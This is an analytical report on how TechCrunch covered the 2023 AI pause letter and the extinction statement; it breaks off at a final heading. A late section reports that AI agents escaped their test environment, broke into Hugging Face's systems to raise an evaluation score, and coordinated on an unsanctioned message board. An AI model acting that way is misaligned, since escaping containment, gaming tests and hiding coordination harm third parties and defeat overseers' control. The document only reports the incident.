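# TechCrunch's coverage of the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

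## The two documents and the record of TechCrunch's coverage

In the spring of 2023, two nonprofits published warnings about artificial intelligence, and some of the most prominent people in the field signed them. In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published a single sentence that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The technology news site TechCrunch reported on both, and some of its staff also gave their own opinions on its podcasts.

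Michael Arrington and Keith Teare founded TechCrunch in 2005, and its main readers are start-up founders and investors. Yahoo owned the site in 2023, and the private equity firm Apollo owned Yahoo. In March 2025 Yahoo sold TechCrunch to its present owner, the media investment firm Regent (Axios, *Yahoo sells TechCrunch to investment firm Regent*, 2025), but kept a small stake (Roush, *Yahoo sells TechCrunch for undisclosed amount*, 2025).

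### The pause letter

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter for short, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on AI labs, meaning the companies that train the largest models, to stop "for at least 6 months" the training of any system "more powerful than GPT-4", the language model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

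The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not define "more powerful" in the letter, but it proposed computation as the measure in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). FLI wrote that most researchers regard the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for the power of the resulting model, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. It did not say what the threshold should be. FLI did specify that the pause would not affect AI research in general, products already on the market, or anyone outside the "very small pool of actors" able to train at that scale.

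FLI acknowledged in the FAQs that the work it proposed would take longer than the six-month pause. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with lawmakers on new regulatory authorities, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. FLI hoped that competing companies would use the pause to start coordinating. It believed that the labs wanted a pause too but felt too much competitive pressure to stop alone.

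The letter presents the risks as four questions: whether people should let machines flood their information channels with "propaganda and untruth"; automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones; develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"; and risk losing control of civilisation. The questions about propaganda and jobs concerned systems that people were already using or expected soon, while the other two concerned machines that nobody had built. The letter does not mention bias or discrimination. FLI did care about them, or at least quickly said so. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put them first in a list of harms on 31 March. But the omission left the letter open to criticism. Its first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. *Statement from the listed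 authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the research institute DAIR, responded that the harms of AI "are real and present".

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter in consultation with outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Other signatories first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign it. The best known were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The list of prominent signatories in FLI's PDF of the letter also includes Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, and three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees to build safer systems, were best placed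 to carry out the requested pause, but the list includes none of them.

Published counts of the letter's signatures are inconsistent. The letter is dated 22 March, but it reached most readers a week later. Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 names on 29 March, and Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, reported more than 1,200 on the morning of 30 March. Akhil claimed over 30,000 on 31 March, but the PDF that FLI produced on 5 May gives 27,565. The count on FLI's website had reached 31,810 by August 2026.

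Somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) admitted that people had maliciously added the names of individuals who never signed. FLI then began to verify each new signatory, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. A backlog of unchecked names, or the removal of false ones, would explain why the total was lower in May than in March. Journalists who wrote about the signatories in the first days were therefore working from a list that FLI had not yet verified.

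### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the extinction statement, is a single 22-word sentence in which the signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". It contains no account of how AI might cause extinction, no estimate of the probability and no list of measures.

CAIS kept the statement short on purpose. Its preamble said that experts, journalists and the public were discussing a broad range of AI risks, but that people still found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. The short statement was meant to overcome this obstacle and create what CAIS called "common knowledge". Experts who privately took the danger seriously would learn how many others did too, and they would all know that this was known. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested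 one sentence instead of a longer letter because more people could agree to it. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post that announced the statement on the forum LessWrong, also expressed hope that the subject would move into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without seeming extreme.

The statement's brevity seems to have helped it win signatures from the leaders of AI labs. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the day of publication, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. Geoffrey Hinton, who shares the Turing Award with Bengio, signed too. Bengio, Russell and Andrew Barto, a co-author of the standard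 textbook on reinforcement learning, signed both the statement and the pause letter. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false names that had embarrassed FLI two months earlier.

The CAIS press release goes further than the 22-word statement it announces. Its headline puts the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the two risks. The signatories had agreed only that the risk belongs among the world's priorities alongside nuclear war, and a person could sign that while thinking extinction quite unlikely. The press release also discusses more immediate harms, which the statement does not mention. CAIS wrote that it was crucial to address the harms people already felt, and Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks.

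The two documents differ greatly as requests, although they share signatories and a mood, and news coverage often treated them as parts of one story. FLI's pause letter asked particular companies to stop a particular activity for a stated time, and anyone could check afterwards whether they had. The extinction statement ranks a risk but leaves open what anyone should do about it. A chief executive could sign the statement, start a larger training run the following week and even defend the run as a contribution to safety, whereas doing so after signing the pause letter would have been a public contradiction. This probably helps explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement but are missing from FLI's list of prominent names, though it does not show whether they were sincere.

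The pause letter does not use the word "extinction". Someone worried about propaganda or jobs could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone, whereas the extinction statement offers no other reason to sign. Support for one is therefore weak evidence of support for the other, and a criticism of one may not apply to the other. For example, the complaint that a pause would be unenforceable does not apply to the extinction statement, which proposes no pause.

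### What TechCrunch published

TechCrunch produced at least three articles and two podcast episodes on the two documents. This account draws on headlines, TechCrunch's episode notes, other publications that cite its reporting, and the critics' own texts, but not on the text of the articles or recordings of the podcasts.

Connie Loizos, who was TechCrunch's editor in chief by the time of its sale to Regent, reported on the pause letter in March. dot.LA, a newsletter on technology in Los Angeles, credited TechCrunch with noticing that nobody inside OpenAI or Anthropic seemed to have signed it. On 31 March, Devin Coldewey covered the reply from the researchers who wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), a research paper, cites his article under the headline "Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter they say 'ignores the actual harms'".

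According to TechCrunch's episode list, the letter also came up that day on Equity, a podcast about the business of start-ups that TechCrunch's *Equity* page describes as the site's flagship. The letter was the last subject in a 35-minute programme about fundraising, the newsletter company Substack and cryptocurrency. The notes to *Burn, community, burn*, by Azevedo, Kell and colleagues, mention it with an audible laugh.

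Natasha Lomas covered the extinction statement on 30 May, the day CAIS released it. Her headline described "OpenAI's Altman and other AI giants" as backing a "warning of advanced AI as 'extinction' risk". Three days later Coldewey joined the host Darrell Etherington on The TechCrunch Podcast, a weekly round-up of the site's stories, for an episode titled *AI doomerism is overblown and other TC news* (2023). "Doomerism" is a critics' label for the belief that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe for humanity. The episode notes suggest that some of the alarm was self-serving. The podcast had little time to return to the question, because TechCrunch announced the end of its production on 14 July.

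The articles by Loizos, Coldewey and Lomas are news reports, while the two podcast episodes contain staff opinion. The two surviving headlines attribute their claims to others. Coldewey's uses "they say" to attribute the accusation to the ethicists, and Lomas's puts "extinction" in quotation marks to attribute the warning to the signatories. The podcast notes are written as "us" and "we", and the June title gives a verdict. Coldewey did both kinds of work, reporting the ethicists' reply in March and arguing in June that the fears were overblown. His later opinion doesn't prove that the earlier article was slanted. An episode in which two staff members agreed with each other also doesn't prove what the newsroom as a whole believed, and the notes don't present it as an editorial position.

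A headline is good evidence of what an editor thought the news was and whom the editor chose to feature. Lomas's headline leads with Altman, though it could have led with Hinton or CAIS. But headlines are poor evidence of what the rest of an article contains, including whom the reporter interviewed, how many paragraphs the critics received, and whether the reporter challenged doubtful claims.

A citation in another publication shows some of what the body of an article said, but only the part the other writer found useful. dot.LA cited one observation from TechCrunch, about the missing labs. That observation may have been central to the report or an aside, and the cautious "seems" in dot.LA's sentence could have come from either publication.

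Episode notes are TechCrunch's own words, which makes them better evidence of staff opinion than any outside summary, but they are written to attract listeners and reduce 20 or 35 minutes of talk to a few sentences. Qualifications tend to be cut first. Notes also vary between copies. The version of the Equity notes on the podcast's host page is much shorter and omits both the open letter and the laugh, so someone who had only that version would not know that the hosts had discussed the letter.

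For the same reason, gaps in the record prove very little. TechCrunch may have quoted FLI's answer to the ethicists even if no surviving headline or citation shows it, and it may have published a sixth or seventh item on the two documents that nobody cited. The evidence establishes which subjects TechCrunch chose, whom two of its headlines put forward and what opinion its June podcast advertised, but it is too limited to support a charge that any of the three articles was unbalanced.

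## The pause letter: a count of names, a joke and the ethicists' reply

Connie Loizos's headline on the pause letter opened with "1,100+ notable signatories". Anyone who read only the headline learned that a large and important group had agreed on something before learning what it wanted. The plus sign suggested the group was still growing. This is an ordinary way to report an open letter, because the signatures are most of what makes it news.

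TechCrunch seems to have applied "notable" to every name on the list, since Fortune's count of all the names on 29 March was also just over 1,100. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* likewise has "over 1,100 notable public figures". Many of the names belonged to prominent people, but some of the most famous were false. PC Gamer, citing Vice, named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping as two of the fakes. Some real signatories walked back their positions, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*.

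In their notes for that week's Equity episode, Azevedo and colleagues listed the subject as "an open letter asking for AI development work to pause — ha". The "ha" follows "pause", so the hosts were probably laughing at the idea that anyone would stop, though they may also have thought the request itself silly. In the same sentence, they mention that they "had some fun with ChatGPT", the best-known product of the race that FLI wanted to interrupt.

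Two letters in a set of podcast notes are weak evidence of a considered position, and joking was normal for Equity. Two weeks earlier, in the notes to *Don't use Sam Altman and AI hype in the same sentence* (2023), TechCrunch called the news cycle the slowest since WeWork and then added "Just kidding". The hosts were also not alone in mocking the letter. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, found much of the commentary critical a day after most people first saw the letter.

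Devin Coldewey's headline put the critics first. "Ethicists fire back" makes the disagreement sound like a fight that FLI had started, although FLI had cited the ethicists' work to support its case. The word "actual" in the quoted charge that the letter "ignores the actual harms" implies that the harms FLI had written about were less real.

### The ethicists' case

The ethicists were Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who are listed as authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Their main argument, in the words of the summary that DAIR published with their statement, was that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". On this view, a letter about "powerful digital minds" assigns to machines the responsibility that belongs to companies. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted at length, they argued that such language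 exaggerates what the systems can do and leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. Users then trust the output too readily, and blame shifts from the builders to the system. The four called this "AI hype", and thought a frightening letter could spread it as well as an advertisement could.

They listed the harms they wanted people to look at instead. Companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale to make products that enriched a few people. Synthetic media was reproducing old forms of oppression and damaging the supply of reliable information. Power was collecting in a few hands, which made social inequality worse.

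FLI's letter did discuss propaganda and job losses, and it asked for watermarking and other ways to tell real media from synthetic. The four accepted that recommendation and pointed out that they had proposed it themselves in 2021, according to the quotations in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. So "ignores" is too strong for synthetic media but fair for exploited workers, the taking of data and discrimination, none of which the letter mentioned. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), virtually all the critics shared the concern that the 2023 letters failed to deal adequately with AI's current problems.

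The four traced FLI's priorities to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future of humanity is a key moral priority. They associated FLI with a vision of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. This is a weak argument against the letter, though it may help explain why FLI exists. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe within the next few decades has reason enough to worry about people already alive, whatever they think about trillions of future ones. The four were also dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed. The charge of longtermism is easier to check in their case, because two MIT students asked the signatories why they had signed.

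The four agreed that it was "indeed time to act", but disagreed with the letter most about the remedy. They rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever companies decide to build, and said the race resulted from decisions "driven by the profit motive". They wanted regulators to demand transparency and accountability and to prevent exploitative labour practices. A six-month pause would change only the speed of development, and companies could observe it without addressing any of these issues.

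Mitchell, who had led ethical AI research at Google and was by then at the AI company Hugging Face, added the practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI had also cited, told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen existential threats. Her research concerned how existing systems could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She was describing a present cause of a possible catastrophe, so her argument doesn't fit neatly on either side of the quarrel between present harms and future catastrophe.

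### FLI's answers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied on 31 March, the day its critics published their statement. In its FAQs, FLI answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether the letter meant that it did not care about present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage among the harms that AI was causing, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. This is a good answer to the charge of indifference, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about the letter itself, because most readers of the letter would never open the FAQs.

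On hype, FLI argued that no natural law prevented AI from matching people at almost any task, and that several labs had made this their stated goal. It therefore assumed that they might succeed sooner than expected, though it conceded that it could be wrong. The ethicists had objected partly to the effect of such talk on people who use chatbots now, which FLI addressed less fully.

FLI's proposal to go by training computation partly addresses Mitchell's objection, because a regulator can measure computation. But FLI gave no threshold, and its wording was inconsistent. It called for a pause on models "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter, but "larger than GPT-4" at the start of the FAQs. Size, computation and ability tend to rise together, but a lab can increase one without increasing the others by the same amount. Mitchell was right about the letter as written, although the problem looks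 fixable.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, responded to the researchers who resented being cited. "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence," he told Reuters. For the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, this defence fails by its own standard. FLI had cited the paper in the letter's opening sentence, which is about "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", and the four had singled out that phrase as a description of something imaginary. Dan Hendrycks, whom FLI had also cited, stood by the letter and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

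Tegmark also rejected the idea that anyone had to choose between the two kinds of risk, and later that year he tried to show mathematically that the quarrel was dangerous. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, he and Peter Park modelled a movement against the replacement of workers by AI as an army that can fight united or in several parts. Each side divides its strength among its parts, and the parts fight one battle at a time. If the AI industry is four times as strong as the movement and has ten parts, their formula gives a united movement about a 60 per cent chance of winning and a movement in five parts about a 0.1 per cent chance.

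That result depends heavily on the opponent's strength. If the industry is only half as strong as the movement, the same formula gives the united movement a 95 per cent chance and the divided one more than 99 per cent. So the case for unity depends on assuming that the threat is very large, which is close to what the ethicists were disputing. In the model, both camps also want the same victory, but Gebru and her co-authors wanted rules for labour and transparency. An alliance that won a pause without those rules would not have given them what they asked for.

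### Why people signed

The MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, wrote *Why They're Worried* for a course in the spring of 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, including professors, company heads and retired academics on five continents.

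Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had really expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both its request and its reasons were wrong. They signed anyway because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious.

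A large majority did not believe in the apocalyptic scenario either. One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Most talked about false information, fraud, lost jobs and the emotional hold chatbots have on people. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that outsourced content moderators were poorly paid and lacked psychological support. Several worried that a few companies were becoming more powerful than states. The ethicists had listed nearly the same concerns, along with the taking of data.

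The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged its bias. Only about a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, and those with moderate or complicated views may have been keener to explain themselves. Nearly all the dated interviews took place in late April and early May, weeks after the ethicists' reply, so some signatories may have adjusted their reasons in response. Still, the study's findings make it unlikely that longtermism, or a fixation on distant catastrophe, dominated most of these people's thinking.

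It does less to defend the letter itself. The ethicists had objected to what FLI wrote and to the effect it would have, and the letter doesn't include signatories' private reasons. Winfield's signature added support to a text about digital minds that doesn't mention content moderators. A count of names leaves out those reasons too, so Vardi, who disagreed with nearly all of the letter, counts the same as Yoshua Bengio, who advised on the draft. If the students' sample is at all representative, the "1,100+" in TechCrunch's headline was a much better measure of alarm about AI than of support for a pause.

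There is better evidence on whether such warnings distract the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or jobs, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe on measures of likelihood and capability.

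One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this difference. The survey design is a more important limit here, because respondents can rate every risk as serious without giving anything up, while a regulator with a fixed staff has to choose among them.

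### After the letter

No lab paused. On the letter's first anniversary, FLI observed that companies had instead made vast investments in infrastructure to train even larger systems. In April 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". He was describing the company's plans, and did not offer the public verification that FLI had wanted. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

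If Equity's "ha" was a prediction, it was correct, but it was also an easy one that most of the signatories interviewed by Struckman and Kupiec would have made. A pause was not absurd in principle. FLI's precedent was recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms: scientists halted some experiments and then agreed on rules at a conference at Asilomar in 1975. But the AI companies were competing to sell products, and each had reason to fear that the others would carry on. The idea persisted, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, according to Fortune (2026).

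The laugh has held up less well as a judgement that the letter would achieve nothing. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, made that case seriously when he called the letter virtue signalling. But in September 2023 Euronews credited it with renewing governments' sense of urgency about AI. FLI had claimed within days of the letter that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used it to press member states on the agency's ethical principles for AI. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay by the philosopher Huw Price, a signatory, records that existential risk from AI became a topic in the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November.

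It is difficult to say how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT was already drawing officials' attention, GPT-4 came out in the same month as the letter, and the extinction statement followed in May. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that talk of existential risk drove hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success produced both the investment and the fear. People who use this explanation to defend the letter against the charge of feeding hype should also be cautious about how much influence on governments they credit to the letter.

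The ethicists' worry about priorities becomes more serious the more the letter influenced governments. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected in 2023 that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She was concerned with what officials do, which neither the interviews at MIT nor the survey experiments measured. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the dispute as unresolved because Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that such a focus simply distracts individuals, but leave open its effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

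## The extinction statement: a report on the lab chiefs and a charge of self-interest

Natasha Lomas's headline on 30 May 2023 named one signatory, Sam Altman, grouped the others as "AI giants", and did not mention the scientists. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had put the scientists first in its press release, which was headed "Top AI Scientists Warn" and named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio before Altman and Demis Hassabis. But the release's list of notable signatories, further down, began with the "CEOs of top AI labs", so CAIS probably had some idea which names reporters would want.

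The New York Times made much the same choice as Lomas. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, opened with a group of industry leaders worried about the technology they were building. This was reasonable news judgement, because Hinton had been giving public warnings since he left Google that spring, whereas the heads of the leading labs had stayed away from the pause letter and their signatures were new. But this choice leads readers to ask what the man who sells ChatGPT wants, rather than whether the warning is true, as they would if it came from scientists.

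Lomas asked that question herself. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes two passages from her report. In one, she wrote that it "speaks volumes about existing AI power structures" that executives at OpenAI, DeepMind, Stability AI and Anthropic were happy to talk about existential risk together but much more reticent about the harms their tools were already causing. In the other, she wrote that the signatories had not called for a pause, which "would risk freezing OpenAI's lead". The second point makes sense because the six-month pause FLI had proposed in March covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI's rivals could have used the time to catch up.

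Her report therefore contained an argument as well as news, which the headline doesn't suggest. Salon was hostile to the statement and presumably quoted her sharpest lines, so the quotations don't show how much of the report she gave to this argument.

Lomas seems to have included CAIS's view too. At least one later account of the statement cites her report for a remark by Dan Hendrycks: "Societies can manage multiple risks at once; it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He counted systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation among the important and urgent risks. This is a fair answer to the ethicists' complaint about distraction, at least in principle. It is a weaker answer to Lomas, who objected to what the executives had chosen to do together. They could also have signed a joint statement about bias, but she saw no sign that they wanted to.

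### The podcast's verdict

Three days later, Darrell Etherington and Devin Coldewey discussed the subject on The TechCrunch Podcast. In the episode notes, TechCrunch called the statement "yet another ominous open letter" and wondered how much of the "fear-mongering" was warranted and how much was "self-serving theater". Having allowed that some of it might be warranted, TechCrunch called AI doomerism "overblown" in the next sentence and suggested that the "blowhards" behind it like it that way. The seven articles listed for the 20-minute episode included Lomas's report, one about an Android app that spied on its users and one about Elizabeth Holmes going to prison.

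This was staff opinion, not the site's editorial line, and it did not come from people keen on the AI industry. Earlier in 2023, Coldewey had discussed on the same podcast how hype was overshadowing AI's "shadier possible cultural side effects", according to TechCrunch's episode notes. He probably doubted the warnings of doom for the same reason he doubted the industry's hype.

The notes combine the claim that the danger is "overblown" with the claim that the people describing it are "self-serving", but the two need different evidence. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from warning people about fires, and fires are still dangerous. "Theater" adds the charge that the speakers don't believe what they are saying, although someone can benefit from a warning and still give it sincerely.

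The notes also describe the signatories as "the voices shouting for regulation the loudest", but the 22-word statement contains no request for regulation. Altman had asked for regulation two weeks earlier, in testimony to the US Senate.

### Advertising, rules and business as usual

The first argument for the charge of self-interest is that the warnings work as advertising, because a company that says its product might end civilisation is also telling buyers that the product is extremely powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recalled columnist Brian Merchant's view that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for a man in Altman's position. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about public panics over technology, had already used Altman as her first example of "AI panic marketing" in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’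 Playbook*, published between the pause letter and the extinction statement. Among the remarks she criticised was his comment to TechCrunch's Connie Loizos that the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

Merchant thought that OpenAI wanted large companies to believe they had to adopt AI to survive the coming upheaval. That is a plausible way to sell software, but it depends on buyers fearing their competitors. An executive who believed that AI might kill everyone would have no obvious reason to buy more of it. The advertising argument therefore explains general talk about AI's power better than it explains the statement's warning about extinction.

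The next part of the case concerns regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be connected to the executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times explained that social media companies such as Facebook had previously asked for regulation and then got a say when legislators wrote the laws. Large firms can also afford licences and audits more easily than small ones.

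Since the extinction statement proposes no rules, this argument depends on what the signatories wanted elsewhere, and their record is mixed. Robert Bateman, a technology writer quoted by Salon, pointed out that weeks earlier Altman had talked about leaving the EU market over proposed transparency requirements for training data. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. Labs that simply wanted expensive regulation to burden their smaller rivals would have had some reason to support the bill. But the three companies' opposition is consistent with the suspicion that they wanted to choose the rules themselves.

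Finally, the signatories kept building. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* makes the point in its headline. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, thought the lack of detail had attracted people like Altman because it "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" without limiting what they could do later. Nobody disputes that they kept building, but there are two possible explanations. The lab chiefs may not have believed the warning, or they may have believed it and thought that someone less careful would build the systems if they stopped. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still gives a version of the second explanation, that holding back would place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This belief is convenient for the head of an AI company, but it may still be sincere.

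In his Fortune column, Meyer shared most of the podcast's suspicions but kept the two questions separate. He wrote that the risk of extinction might exist, "though I remain skeptical", and was more worried that AI would fray society as social media had. TechCrunch's title did not allow that the risk might exist. Suspicion of the lab chiefs was common by then. *Q&A* (2023), in the journalism magazine CJR, reported that people on different sides of the debate saw a "credibility problem" among those giving the warnings.

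### Replies to the charge

Self-interest doesn't explain many of the signatures well. More than a hundred professors of AI signed, along with people who had nothing to sell. One was the environmentalist Bill McKibben, whose own cause competes with AI for attention. When Meyer asked him about that, he said he had seen the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. Hinton had quit his job at Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the harm such systems might do. These signatures show that the warning was more than a marketing exercise. They don't rule out self-interest on Altman's part, though, and the podcast had directed its charge at the loudest voices.

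If talk of extinction were good for business, we would expect more executives to engage in it. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general human abilities. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed the statement, and Mark Zuckerberg was still complaining in July 2026 that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A critic could answer that Microsoft and Meta have other products to sell, while OpenAI had little to offer investors except the power of its models. That may be right, but the charge of self-interest would then apply to only two or three companies, not to the industry in general.

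Altman's history doesn't fit the theory neatly either. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023, when OpenAI had a very successful product, he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. If he were using fear to sell ChatGPT, his warnings would presumably have grown stronger as sales grew. But his record would look much the same to outsiders if he had dropped his fears once they became awkward for his company.

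A motive for making a claim does not show the claim to be false, but this defence helps the extinction statement less than it would help a scientific paper. Readers can check a paper's argument without caring who wrote it. CAIS's 22-word statement gave a judgement and no argument, so it persuades mainly through the authority of its signatories, and their interests are relevant to how much weight it deserves. A sensible reader would discount the signatories with the most to gain, which still leaves a formidable group in Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell.

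CJR raised a further comparison, to the Manhattan Project, when it interviewed John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Veterans of the project founded the Bulletin in 1945. Few people would now dismiss their warnings about nuclear weapons on the grounds that they had helped build the bomb, and their involvement was part of what made them worth hearing. The parallel is imperfect, because those scientists were not competing to sell the technology they warned about.

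TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, published a week after President Biden's executive order on AI, takes a position between the podcast's and CAIS's. It accepts that people may have reached their conclusions about extinction in good faith, but argues that others with different intentions were exploiting them. On this view, the word "theater" could be right about some signatories and badly wrong about others.

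### "Overblown" after the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing them and broke into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned "message board".

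The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence against the charge that these fears were "overblown". On the day of the extinction statement, Emily Bender tweeted that people should worry about the harm companies were doing in the name of AI and "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Software that breaks out of its confinement and attacks strangers without being told to sounded like something from a film at the time. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

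A break-in is still far less serious than extinction. The agents were pursuing a test score, and the incident can't show whether more capable systems would pursue anything worse or whether people could stop them. The ethicists could also cite it to support their argument that harms follow from companies' decisions, since a company built the agents, ran the test and failed to contain them.

The forecasts have become more alarming too. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI systems to their intended goals, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) warns that, inside a lab, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The figure is a judgement, and Hubinger's colleagues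 might choose a very different one.

Whether the alarm was "overblown" also depends on what Etherington and Coldewey were comparing it with. If they meant that the chatbots of 2023 were not about to kill anyone, they were right, and at least one signatory of the extinction statement now says something similar. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei considers the 2023 pause letter premature because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or run cyberattacks. He compared studying the dangers of those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. But the extinction statement was about future systems, and its signatories asked only that the risk be a priority, so a person could reject doomerism and still sign.

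Some critics have changed their views. On the day TechCrunch's episode came out, Matteo Wong of The Atlantic published an article calling AI doomerism "a decoy". The summary of his later article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), describes the industry's apocalyptic voices as more panicked and "harder to dismiss". That article appeared almost a year before the break-in.

### "Self-serving" after the calls to slow down

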